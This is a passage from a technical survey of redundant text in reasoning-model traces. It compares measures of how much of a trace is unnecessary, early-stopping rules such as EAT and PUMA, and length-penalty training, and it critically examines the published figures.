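The difference is statistically significant but small. Replacing a random step with irrelevant text causes a loss of only two points, which suggests that a trace can do without almost any single step. One likely reason is that other steps contain the same information. In the hall example, steps 2 and 5 both give 408 as the product, so if one is damaged, the model can still use the other. A test that removes one step at a time could make both look unimportant, even though the model needs at least one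 of them. Bogdan and colleagues list such overlapping causes among the things their method doesn't yet handle.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score to catch backups. They make small random changes to the numbers in a step and force an answer straight after it, under two conditions. With the earlier steps intact, the fall in the probability of the model's original answer shows whether the step is necessary. With the earlier steps damaged too, the difference between the intact and the damaged step shows whether it is sufficient. The True-Thinking Score averages the sizes of the two effects:

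$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\text{ATE}_{\text{nec}}| + |\text{ATE}_{\text{suf}}|\big)$$

ATE stands for average treatment effect, the statistical term for the average difference an intervention makes. In the hall example, step 7 reaches 369 by a second method. Suppose that damaging this step lowers the probability of 369 from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 70% to 10% when they are damaged. The effects are 0.01 and 0.60, so the score is their average, about 0.31, whereas a test of necessity alone would give a score near zero.

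Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has minimal effect on the answer. They count steps that score 0.005 or less, which means the two effects add up to at most one percentage point. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this standard, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and some were self-checks.

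Decorative and influential steps alternated within the same trace, and later steps tended to score higher. This seems to conflict with the idle later text that Scalena and colleagues describe, but the scoring procedure may explain much of the difference. Once all the earlier steps are damaged, a late sentence such as "So the answer is 369" gives the model an answer to copy, so it scores high even if it adds nothing to an undamaged trace. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, which shows only that the model can use the step. Changing numbers also suits calculations better than planning or backtracking sentences, which often contain no numbers.

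Removing many steps at once is a stronger test, because it can remove a step along with the others that could make up for its absence. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and gave the rest back to the model, which kept most of its accuracy on MATH. Deleting the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly. The model could therefore answer from about half the text once the full trace existed, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could have found the remaining steps without writing the others first.

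### Checks that find no error

A check that finds no error is the hardest case for all these methods. When a trace already contains a correct calculation, the model will usually give the right answer whether or not it checks, so cutting, damaging and resampling will all make the check appear to have no effect. To test whether checks work, an experimenter has to introduce an error that the check should catch.

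Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing numbers earlier in the trace while leaving a correct self-check in place. In one example, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored a correct check and gave a wrong answer. They also calculated the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the activations during an ignored check. This could make the model use the check and correct the error, so at least some ignored checks contained usable information.

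Tests that use planted errors probably overstate how well checks work. A model can easily spot a randomly changed digit by repeating the calculation, but if it has misread a question, it may misread it the same way when it checks its work. The model's own mistakes are a better test, but they are rare on tasks it does well, so measuring their effect takes many complete traces.

Suppose a model's first answer is right in 92 of 100 runs, and its later checks correct 3 of the 8 wrong answers but make 1 of the right answers wrong. The final answer matches the first in 96 runs, and an experiment on any one of those runs would probably find that the checks had no effect. Across all 100 runs, checking still raises accuracy by 2 points. Kang and colleagues measured gains of about this size. At these rates, the gain would be twice its standard error with about 400 complete traces.

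## Working out the redundant share of a trace

If a trace has $L$ tokens and the model settles on its answer at token $t$, the redundant share is

$$1 - \frac{t}{L}$$

The difficulty lies in choosing $t$. Take an invented trace of 5,000 tokens that ends in a right answer.

| Event | Token | Share of the trace after it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probe becomes confident in the final answer | 500 | 90% |
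| Forced answer first matches the final answer | 1,500 | 70% |
| Forced answer matches at every later cut | 2,500 | 50% |
| Final answer first appears in the text | 3,000 | 40% |

Published work uses all four of these figures, usually under the same name, "redundancy" or "overthinking". The settling point measured by forced answers is token 2,500, because the answer still changes between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Stopping the trace at token 1,500 would give the right answer, but stopping it at 2,000 might not.

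### Averaging over traces

A second choice arises when there is more than one trace. Suppose a 1,000-token trace is 80% redundant and a 9,000-token trace is 20% redundant. The average per trace is 50%. But the redundant text comes to 800 plus 1,800 tokens, which is 2,600 out of 10,000, or 26% of all the tokens. In symbols, with $r_i$ for the redundant share of trace $i$ and $L_i$ for its length, the two averages over $n$ traces are

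$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i r_i L_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

The average of the redundant shares of individual traces describes a typical trace. To estimate how much computation a developer could save, the measure to use is the total number of redundant tokens divided by the total number of tokens across all traces. The average will usually be higher, because long traces tend to come from hard problems, where less of the text is redundant.

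The redundant share also depends on how results are averaged across tests. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates six open-weight models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. It reports that 64.3% of a trace's tokens are redundant, an average that gives equal weight to four groups of questions. One group, MATH500, contains 500 of the questions and has the highest redundant share, 78.8%. If every question counted equally, the average would be about 70%.

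### The shortest opening that gives the right answer

Zhai and colleagues produced the highest published shares, in a study from May 2026. They look only at traces that end in a right answer. They split each trace into $N$ steps and find $k^*$, the smallest number of opening steps after which the model, forced to answer, gives the right answer. The redundancy is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

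If the forced answer first becomes correct after step 6 of a 40-step trace, the trace is 85% redundant. The same definition gives the 70% row in the 5,000-token example, because it doesn't require the forced answer to stay correct afterwards.

They ran four models on 60 GSM8K problems and 150 MATH-500 problems, three times each. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 ended in a correct answer. As a check, they gave the truncated traces to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long traces, and told it to work out the answer from the partial reasoning alone.

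| Model | Test | Redundancy by the model's own forced answer | Redundancy by GPT-4o-mini's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 90.6% | 33.5% |
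| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight rows, the first step alone was enough to reach the answer in at least half of the traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on a problem about the domain of log x², although the answer was available after the first. On a problem about converting between number bases, it needed all 45 of its steps.

An opening step rarely contains a solution, so in many of these cases the model must have got the answer from the question and its training. This probably explains much of the gap between the two columns, though Zhai and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Either way, GPT-4o-mini needed most of the text that Qwen3 could do without. GPT-4o-mini was also given the problem and may sometimes have solved it without the trace, so a reader who relied only on the text might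 need even more of it.

There are several reasons to treat the high figures with caution, starting with how they are averaged. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B needed an average of 7.2 steps out of 46.1, so 84% of all its steps were redundant, compared with 91% for the average trace. The same calculation gives 85% for Qwen3 and 64% for DeepSeek-R1, 5 or 6 points below the figures in the table.

Selecting only right answers also leaves out many traces. Only 58% of the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 traces counted as right, whereas Guan and colleagues measured 93.1% accuracy for the same model on the full test. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response may explain part of the difference, since Guan and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy was also lowest among the longest traces, so the sample is probably missing many long traces on hard problems, where redundancy tends to be lower.

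Zhai and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. The main table has 69.0%, but when they checked whether their way of splitting traces affected the result, they got about 76% with every setting, including the one they used for the table. They describe the check as agreeing with the reported value to within 0.3 points and don't explain the difference.

A smaller problem is that the definition can understate redundancy in short traces. It always counts at least one step as necessary, so a five-step trace can't be more than 80% redundant, even if the model knew the answer from the start. The 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K traces average 5.5 steps, which may be why its redundant share there is so much lower than the others.

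### Does the reward explain it?

Zhai and colleagues use a simple model of reasoning to prove that no finite expected stopping time is optimal when the reward ignores length. In this setup, a problem requires $K$ successful advances. At each step, the reasoning model can try to advance, which works with probability $p$, or write idle text, or stop. It gets a reward of 1 if it has made at least $K$ advances when it stops, regardless of the number of steps.

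The proof takes any policy with a finite expected stopping time and improves it by making it keep trying whenever it would have stopped too soon. But the improved policy stops once it has made $K$ advances. If $K$ is 3 and $p$ is one half, that takes at most six further attempts on average, and the policy always succeeds. So the improved policy is optimal and has a finite expected stopping time, which contradicts the theorem.

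The theorem's conclusion that stopping is never best does hold for a model that can't tell whether its attempts have worked. If $K$ is 1 and $p$ is one half, stopping after five attempts leaves a 3% chance of failure, and a sixth attempt halves it. Real models can check their work, but not perfectly, so they fall between this case and that of a model that always knows whether an attempt has worked.

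Even in that case, the argument explains why a model would keep attempting the problem, not why it would repeat itself. Redundant text doesn't affect the reward, so the reward neither causes redundancy nor discourages it. Something else must determine the amount, because Zhai and colleagues found redundant shares from 61% to 93% in models that they say were trained with this kind of reward. They recommend adding a length penalty but did not train a model to test this.

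### Comparing a response with the shortest correct one

All the measures so far look for a point inside a trace. Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, compare whole responses instead. They have a group of models answer each question several times and take the shortest correct response as an estimate of the length needed. A model's global overthinking score is how much longer its responses are on average:

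$$O_g = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\big(\text{average length of the model's responses to } q - \text{shortest correct response to } q\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions. If the shortest correct response to the question for the 5,000-token trace had 1,200 tokens, 3,800 of the trace's tokens (76%) would be redundant. This is a fifth figure, in addition to the four in the opening table.

Pu and colleagues report their scores in tokens, averaged over MATH500, GPQA and ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles). QwQ-32B scored 11,248, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 4,001, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that doesn't write long traces, scored 219. A second score, the "local envelope", is the gap between a model's longest and shortest responses to the same question. QwQ-32B scored 13,662 on it, but one very long response per question is enough to make this score high.

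Unlike the other measures, this one also counts detours the model takes before it settles on an answer. Its weakness is the baseline, because the shortest correct response may be a lucky guess or come from a model that has memorized the answer. The score then counts another model's necessary working as waste. The baseline also gets shorter as researchers sample more responses. In the data from Zhai and colleagues, the shortest of two correct DeepSeek-R1 traces was 11.8% shorter than a randomly chosen correct one, and the shortest of three was 16.3% shorter.

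### Published shares

The table gives the redundant share from ten studies. Pu and colleagues are not in it, because their scores are not shares.

| Study | Year | Models | Task | Share counts the text after | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Elementary-school word problems | The first written solution | 61% |
| Kang and colleagues | 2025 | Eight reasoning models | Maths | The first written candidate answer | 17–48% |
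| Liu and Wang | 2025 | 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | Maths | The last change of forced answer, in steps | About 40% |
| *APR* | 2026 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Maths | The sentence that first states the final answer | 40% for right answers, 43% for wrong ones |
| Boppana and colleagues | 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | The point where the probe reaches 95% confidence | 68% |
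| Datta and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3-4B | Maths with numeric answers | The last change of forced answer | 43%, apparently leaving out traces with no change |
| Scalena and colleagues | 2026 | gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 26B | Questions the models fail without reasoning | The largest jump in confidence | 32–57% and 77–87% |
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | 2026 | Five models | Maths and science | The first forced answer that matches the final one | 41–52% |
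| Zhai and colleagues | 2026 | Four models | Maths | The first right forced answer, in steps, for right traces only | 61–93% |
| Guan and colleagues | 2026 | Six models | Maths, science and programming | The earliest cut where forced answers are most often right | 41–74% |

The lowest figures mostly come from written answers, but definitions can differ a lot even among studies that use forced answers. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* reports that slightly over half of the tokens are redundant, while Guan and colleagues report 74.4% and Zhai and colleagues about 91%. Different benchmarks explain part of the spread. On MATH500 alone, Guan and colleagues report 92.0% for their version of the model, close to Zhai and colleagues' figure.

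For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the redundant share on the same kind of problem is 61.3% in one study and 82.4% in the other, a gap that the test can't explain. One likely cause is how much the model could write after the trace was cut. Zhai and colleagues opened a box for the answer and allowed 64 tokens, so the model had to answer almost at once. Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Under those conditions, the model got 81.6% of MATH500 right with no trace. It may have done its working in the answer, which doesn't count towards the length of the trace.

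### What moves the figure

**Difficulty** has the most consistent effect. Zhai and colleagues tested four models on MATH-500, whose problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5, and all four had less redundancy at level 5 than at level 1. Redundancy fell from 71.5% to 58.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73.1% to 46.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The number of steps DeepSeek-R1 needed rose from 1.6 to 19.0. Guan and colleagues found redundancy of 78.8% on MATH-500 and 57.2% on three years of AIME problems. Pu and colleagues wrote 500 very easy questions, and models that used more tokens were no more accurate on the maths ones.

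The effect of **model size** is less clear. Boppana and colleagues could read the answer earlier in larger models, but only on questions that mainly need recall. Guan and colleagues found redundant shares of 66.7%, 64.8% and 68.6% in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Model family made more difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a share of 41.1% and wrote about 5,000 tokens per trace, while the two Qwen3 models had shares above 70% and wrote at least 10,000.

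**Selecting which traces to count** can raise or lower the figure. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the models could answer without reasoning, which removes the most redundant traces. Guan and colleagues kept all traces, including those where no forced answer was right. In those traces, every cut has zero accuracy and so ties for the highest. Their rule then picks the start and counts the whole trace as redundant. If 30 of 100 traces were like this and the rest were 50% redundant, the average would be 65%.

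The number of answers sampled at each cut also affects Guan and colleagues' result. Suppose the chance that a forced answer is right rises from 90% to 100% halfway through a trace, so the true redundant share is 50%. With four answers per cut, all four will be right at the first cut about 66% of the time, and the whole trace will then count as redundant. With 16 answers, this happens about 19% of the time. Guan and colleagues' average was 64.3% with 16 answers per cut and 74.7% when they recalculated it with four. It was still falling as the number of answers reached 16, so the true average by their definition may be lower.

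Multiple choice makes early matches more likely, because a model can guess the right letter. In the data from Datta and colleagues, the redundant share is higher for multiple choice than for numeric answers once the count includes traces whose answer never changes. The two kinds of question also differ in subject, so the format may not be the only cause.

A redundant share counted from the first right answer includes text that changes the answer to a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues forced answers from models that take images and text, and found that the models went from the right answer to a wrong final answer on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. They argue that lucky guesses would have made this more common on multiple-choice questions, but the free-form questions may have been harder.

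The redundant share varies between traces even when the model, question and definition are the same. Guan and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question and found that two traces from the same model on the same question differed by 20 points on average. Zhai and colleagues found much less variation, with a standard deviation of 3 to 11 points depending on the model, but they compared only traces with correct answers and at most three per question. An average over thousands of traces is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular trace is redundant.

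### Models that the table leaves out

Every model in the table is open-weight, because all the measurements except the comparison with the shortest correct response need raw traces or activations. That comparison needs only the length and correctness of each response, so it could be used on a closed model whose developer reports the token count of each trace, but Pu and colleagues tested only open-weight models.

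None of the ten studies measured an agent, a model that works through a long task by taking actions and reasoning about the results. Datta and colleagues come closest, measuring single decisions about which tool to choose or what to search for. An agent that runs a program can't settle on an answer that depends on the output until the program has run, so the redundant share for a single question may be a poor estimate of the share for a trace with dozens of such steps.

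## Deciding when to stop a trace early

If the answer often settles halfway through a trace, stopping there would save tokens. But the redundant shares in the previous section all come from finished traces. An early-stopping system has to decide while the model is still writing, without information about how the trace will end or whether the current answer is right.

At any point in a trace, the system can force an answer and stop, or let the model continue. Continuing may correct a wrong answer, make a right one wrong or change nothing. The table covers 1,000 invented traces of 6,000 tokens each, 750 of which end on the right answer. Each row compares the answers forced at one stopping point with the same traces' final answers.

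| Cut after | Right, stays right | Right, then spoiled | Wrong, then corrected | Wrong, stays wrong | Accuracy if stopped | Accuracy if continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 450 | 50 | 300 | 200 | 50% | 75% |
| 2,000 tokens | 690 | 30 | 60 | 220 | 72% | 75% |
| 4,000 tokens | 735 | 35 | 15 | 215 | 77% | 75% |

Stopping after 500 tokens would lower accuracy by 25 points. Continuing past 2,000 tokens adds a net 30 right answers and uses 4 million more tokens, or about 133,000 tokens per added right answer, which may or may not be worthwhile. Continuing past 4,000 tokens turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, so stopping there saves a third of the tokens and raises accuracy by 2 points. For 95% of the traces, stopping at 4,000 tokens would not change whether the answer is right.

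The same reasoning applies to a single trace. Let $p$ be the probability that the current answer is right, $c$ the chance that continuing corrects a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Continuing changes the expected accuracy by

$$(1-p)\,c - p\,s$$

which is zero when $p = c/(c+s)$. If $c$ is 30% and $s$ is 2%, stopping pays only once the current answer is about 94% likely to be right. If both are 10%, it pays at 50%. Counting the cost of tokens lowers these thresholds. No rule can observe $p$, $c$ or $s$ directly. Most rules estimate $p$ from some sign of the model's confidence and apply one threshold to every question, although $c$ and $s$ differ from one kind of question to another.

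### Right answers that later turn wrong

Caldarella and colleagues forced models to answer once after every line of a trace. They counted harmful overthinking when at least one of these answers was right but the final answer was wrong. Averaged over models that take images and text, final accuracy was 66.5% and the rate of harmful overthinking was 10.1%. So models gave the right answer at some point in 76.6% of traces, and ended on it in about 87% of those.

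The harmful rate was higher for two models on text-only tests.

| Model | Test | Final accuracy | At least one right forced answer | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Caldarella and colleagues read too much into the fourth column when they treat it as the accuracy of ideal stopping and conclude that models are limited by their inability to stop at the right time. Suppose a model has narrowed a question to two options and wavers between them for 100 lines. It will almost certainly name the right one at some point. If it then picks its final answer at random, half of such questions will count as harmful overthinking, even though the later text didn't make the answer worse. This is less likely on AIME, where answers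 are whole numbers up to 999, but a model can still waver between two numbers, and the test has only 30 problems.

They also report that the probability of still being right falls to around 20% about 100 steps after the first right answer. This seems to conflict with the 87% of traces that keep a right answer to the end. The likely explanation is that few traces run for 100 steps after their first right answer, and those that do tend to come from questions the model finds hard.

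In 4,842 cases where continued reasoning turned a right answer wrong, a judge model compared the full trace with the last prefix that gave the right answer to identify why the answer changed. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause for any pair of model and test. Most cases involved misreading the image or changing the answer without a good reason. In one, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, which contradicted its own explanation that herring would increase.

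When Caldarella and colleagues stopped each trace after the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, the average length fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy fell by 2.2 points. They also report that the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, but this result is less reliable than the loss of accuracy because it is hard to reconcile with their definition. Stopping a trace can't add right forced answers to it, yet accuracy and the harmful rate sum to 82.7% for the stopped traces, while only 76.6% of the full traces ever gave a right answer. Both figures could be correct if they come from different sets of traces, but then the rise in the harmful rate may not be an effect of stopping.

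Guan and colleagues reduce the influence of lucky answers by forcing 16 answers at each cut, with cuts at paragraph breaks about 256 tokens apart. They find the cut with the highest share of right answers, and measure how far that share has fallen by the end of the trace. These are the averages over six models, with 16 traces per question:

| Test | Tokens after the best cut | Accuracy lost by the end |
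|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| AIME, three years | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.4% | 16.98 points |

MATH500 has the most redundant text and the smallest loss, so stopping early there would mainly save tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping early might also preserve correct answers.

However, part of the loss arises by chance, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If a model has the same 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 cuts, and 16 answers are sampled per cut, the best cut will show about 73% accuracy on average. The method will then record a loss of about 23 points where nothing was lost. Chance matters much less on MATH500, where the models are nearly always right. Guan and colleagues' check supports this explanation, since the average loss over all tests fell from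 11.07 points with four answers per cut to 9.03 with 16. The true loss on GPQA-Diamond is therefore probably smaller than 17 points, though we can't tell from the data by how much.

Guan and colleagues also compared accuracy at each cut with accuracy at the previous one. Early in a trace, accuracy rises more often than it falls. Later, most steps leave it unchanged, and in some late stretches it falls more often than it rises. This matches the pattern in the invented table, but finding where the balance shifts requires checking many answers against the solution.

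### Stopping when uncertainty levels off

A rule for stopping a trace during generation needs a signal that doesn't depend on knowing the solution. Boppana and colleagues stopped when an answer probe was confident, but this requires training a probe for each model. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler signal that uses only next-token probabilities.

1. Each time the model finishes a paragraph, add the marker that closes the trace. Some older models also need a phrase such as "The final answer:".
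2. Read the probability $p_i$ of every possible next token and compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

3. Update a running mean $M$ and a running variance $V$:

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha E, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha(E-M)^2$$

4. If $V$, after a correction for having started at zero, is below a threshold $\delta$, stop and let the model answer. Otherwise remove the marker and let the model continue.

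If the next token is equally likely to be any of four letters, the entropy is 1.39. If one letter has a 97% probability and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. The rule ends the trace when the entropy stops changing, even if it is still high. A model that stayed evenly split between two answers would therefore trigger it, although Wang and colleagues find that entropy usually keeps fluctuating when a model can't solve a problem.

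The check takes about as much compute as generating one extra token, but the rule reacts slowly. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the value that Wang and colleagues found to work for most problems, the update after each paragraph keeps 80% of the old variance. Even if the entropy became constant, $V$ would need at least 21 paragraphs to fall from 0.1 to 0.001.

Wang and colleagues report that the rule used 12% to 22% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without lowering accuracy. This saving is relative to a fixed token limit for every question, not to full traces, so it measures the benefit of adapting the length to the problem. They simulated the stops afterwards on one long trace per question and tried 40 thresholds on the test questions. A developer would have to choose one threshold in advance and might save less.

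The results on GPQA-Diamond show the rule's main weakness. The rule saved tokens when Wang and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model ended with at least an 80% chance of a right answer, but it gave no gain on the full test. When the model never found the answer, the entropy didn't settle and the trace ran to the 10,000-token limit. When the chance of a right answer fell as the model went on, the rule often stopped the trace after the best point. A live system can't filter questions by the model's chance of a right answer, because that requires the solutions.

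The signal to stop can come from a different model than the one writing the trace. A 1.5-billion-parameter model could decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter model, and a local 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did the same for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saving at least a minute on each of three AIME problems. The Qwen model could do this because Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning text, which the leading closed models no longer do.

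### Stopping when the steps repeat

The answer can look stable while the model is still working through the problem. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* therefore uses a rule called PUMA, which first checks whether the text has started to repeat itself and then checks the answer.

1. A small model turns each step into a list of numbers and compares it with the step before. It learned from labelled examples to tell steps that make progress from steps that restate earlier ones. If the cosine similarity is above 0.35, PUMA flags the step.
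2. At a flagged step, PUMA forces an answer and computes its confidence, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% scores 98.3%.
3. PUMA waits for the next flagged step and forces another answer. It stops if the first answer's confidence was above 98%, the second answer is the same, and confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03.
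4. If these checks keep failing, a fallback applies after 50 steps. It stops the trace after several repetitive steps in a row, provided that some earlier answer had a confidence above 80%.

Suppose PUMA flagged steps 4 and 5 in the problem about the hall with 39 broken seats. The forced answers would be 369 and 408, and because they differ, the model would continue. If PUMA flagged steps 4 and 6 instead, both answers would be 369. With enough confidence, PUMA would then stop the trace, which would remove the independent derivation in step 7.

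Across five models and five tests, PUMA cut tokens by 26.2% on average, including the tokens it spent on forced answers. The paper also reports a slight gain in average accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%, but this average weights five tests of very different sizes equally. Most of that gain came from a 10-point rise on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Accuracy was unchanged on GPQA-Diamond, 0.4 points lower on MATH-500 and 2.0 points lower on a set of olympiad problems. The results support the claim that PUMA roughly preserves accuracy, but not that PUMA improves it.

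Removing parts of the rule from the same model shows what each part does.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 58.0% | 0% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Without the repetition check | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Without the second matching answer | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Without the confidence threshold | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Without the fallback | 59.2% | 22.6% |

Without the repetition check, PUMA forces 3.3 times as many answers and stops too soon more often. The fallback accounts for over a third of the saving. In 53% to 68% of the traces that the fallback stopped, both the full trace and the shortened one gave a wrong answer, so much of this saving comes from problems that the model would have failed anyway. In about 70% of the traces that the other checks stopped, both answers were right.

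Saving tokens doesn't always save time, because checking whether to stop takes time too. PUMA made the 7-billion-parameter model 1.4 times as fast and a 14-billion-parameter model 1.28 times as fast. On programming problems, with an adjusted similarity threshold, it saved 18% to 19% of tokens and lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy.

### Why hindsight saves more

PUMA saves 26.2% on average, one of the better live results. That is roughly half to two-thirds of the redundant share that *Stop When Reasoning Converges* measured in the same kind of trace.

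Guan and colleagues calculated the upper limit for three kinds of decision by using their forced answers to pick the best choice in hindsight. A system can decide before the trace whether to reason at all, set a token limit for each question, or choose a stopping point for each trace. The table shows the share of full-trace tokens needed to match the 72.3% accuracy of full traces, and the highest accuracy possible at any token count.

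| Decision | Tokens needed to match full traces | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reason fully or not at all | 71.4% | 73% |
| Token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| Stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% |

The order of the rows follows from the definitions. A token limit can be zero or unlimited, so it can reproduce any choice between full reasoning and none, and separate stopping points can reproduce any token limit. The finding is the size of the gaps between rows. Guan and colleagues also adapted one published method of each kind, and each fell short of the best possible result for its kind.

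One reason is that the best choice depends on which answers are right. In the invented table, someone who knew the results could stop 940 traces after 2,000 tokens and continue only the 60 that would be corrected, reaching 78% accuracy with an average of 2,240 tokens. A rule that can't distinguish those 60 traces from the 220 that stay wrong and the 30 that lose a right answer has to treat all 310 alike. Its accuracy is 72% if it stops them and 75% if it continues them.

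A live rule must also wait for evidence that a hindsight calculation already has, so it can recognise a settling point only some way past it. PUMA waits for a second flagged step, and the entropy rule waits for its running variance to fall.

The limits are also too generous. Choosing the best cut of each trace favors lucky measurements, as it did for the accuracy losses, and this probably inflates the 81%. Guan and colleagues also count only the tokens in the trace, leaving out those spent on checking whether to stop, which can exceed the tokens saved. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* compared PUMA with DEER, an earlier method that stops once the model's confidence in a forced answer is high enough. With an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model on GPQA-Diamond, DEER used about four times as many tokens as the full traces.

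### Stopping too soon

A rule that saves tokens can also make a model stop reasoning too early, a failure researchers call underthinking. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* popularised the term in January 2025 to describe the abandoned approaches it found in wrong responses. Whereas early exit cuts reasoning short, the paper's remedy made words that open a new approach less likely, so that the model would develop its current one further.

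Measures of the redundant share can't detect when a model abandons a good approach before it produces an answer. Every forced answer along the way may be wrong, so the trace looks like an ordinary failure. Judging a method only on easy questions also hides this problem, as the results for Qwen3-30B-Thinking in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* show.

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens saved | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens saved |
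|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 94.4% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Prompt that sets a word limit | 89.2% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 55.9% |
| Stop when forced answers agree | 57.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% | 94.4% |
| PUMA | 94.2% | 28.8% | 90.0% | 21.0% |

The word limit saved about the same share of tokens on both tests, but it lowered the score by 5 points on MATH-500 and 47 on AIME. Someone who tested it only on MATH-500 might accept the loss. PUMA's gain on AIME is two problems out of 30.

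OptimalThinkingBench (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures both overly long and overly short reasoning. It combines simple questions, on which long reasoning is wasteful, with hard problems, on which too little reasoning leads to wrong answers, so a model that always writes briefly or always writes at length does badly on one of the two sets.

The two errors are hardest to separate on problems that a model may not be able to solve. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a rule that stops a trace when the variance of its entropy falls too slowly, which would save the tokens their method now uses on problems the model can't solve. But a problem that the model would solve after 9,000 tokens may look just as unsettled at 5,000 as one it will never solve, so the rule could also stop traces that would have reached the answer.

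## Training with length penalties and what it removes

Unlike a stopping rule, training with a length limit can change the trace a model writes. In an example from *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model with a 2,000-token limit used 453 tokens to understand the problem and reached the limit before it found its mistake. After training under a length limit, the model used 166 tokens on that part and solved the problem.

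Training with a length penalty uses the same loop that produced R1-Zero, but a short correct response gets a higher reward than a long one. This makes everything in the short correct responses more likely, without identifying which sentences were unnecessary in the long ones. Some of the short responses are short because the model skipped a needless recheck, and others because it guessed correctly.

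### Four reward formulas

Hou and colleagues keep the correctness reward and cut every response $Y$ at a limit of $L$ tokens before grading it:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens of } Y \text{ contain a correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training runs in rounds, with limits of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens. Each round starts from the version of the model that writes the shortest responses while losing no more than a tenth of its accuracy on older AIME problems.

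Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length $n$ in the prompt, so that users can choose the length later. The reward for a response of $\ell$ tokens is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

with $\alpha = 0.0003$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A variant called L1-Max treats $n$ as an upper limit:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n - \ell) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

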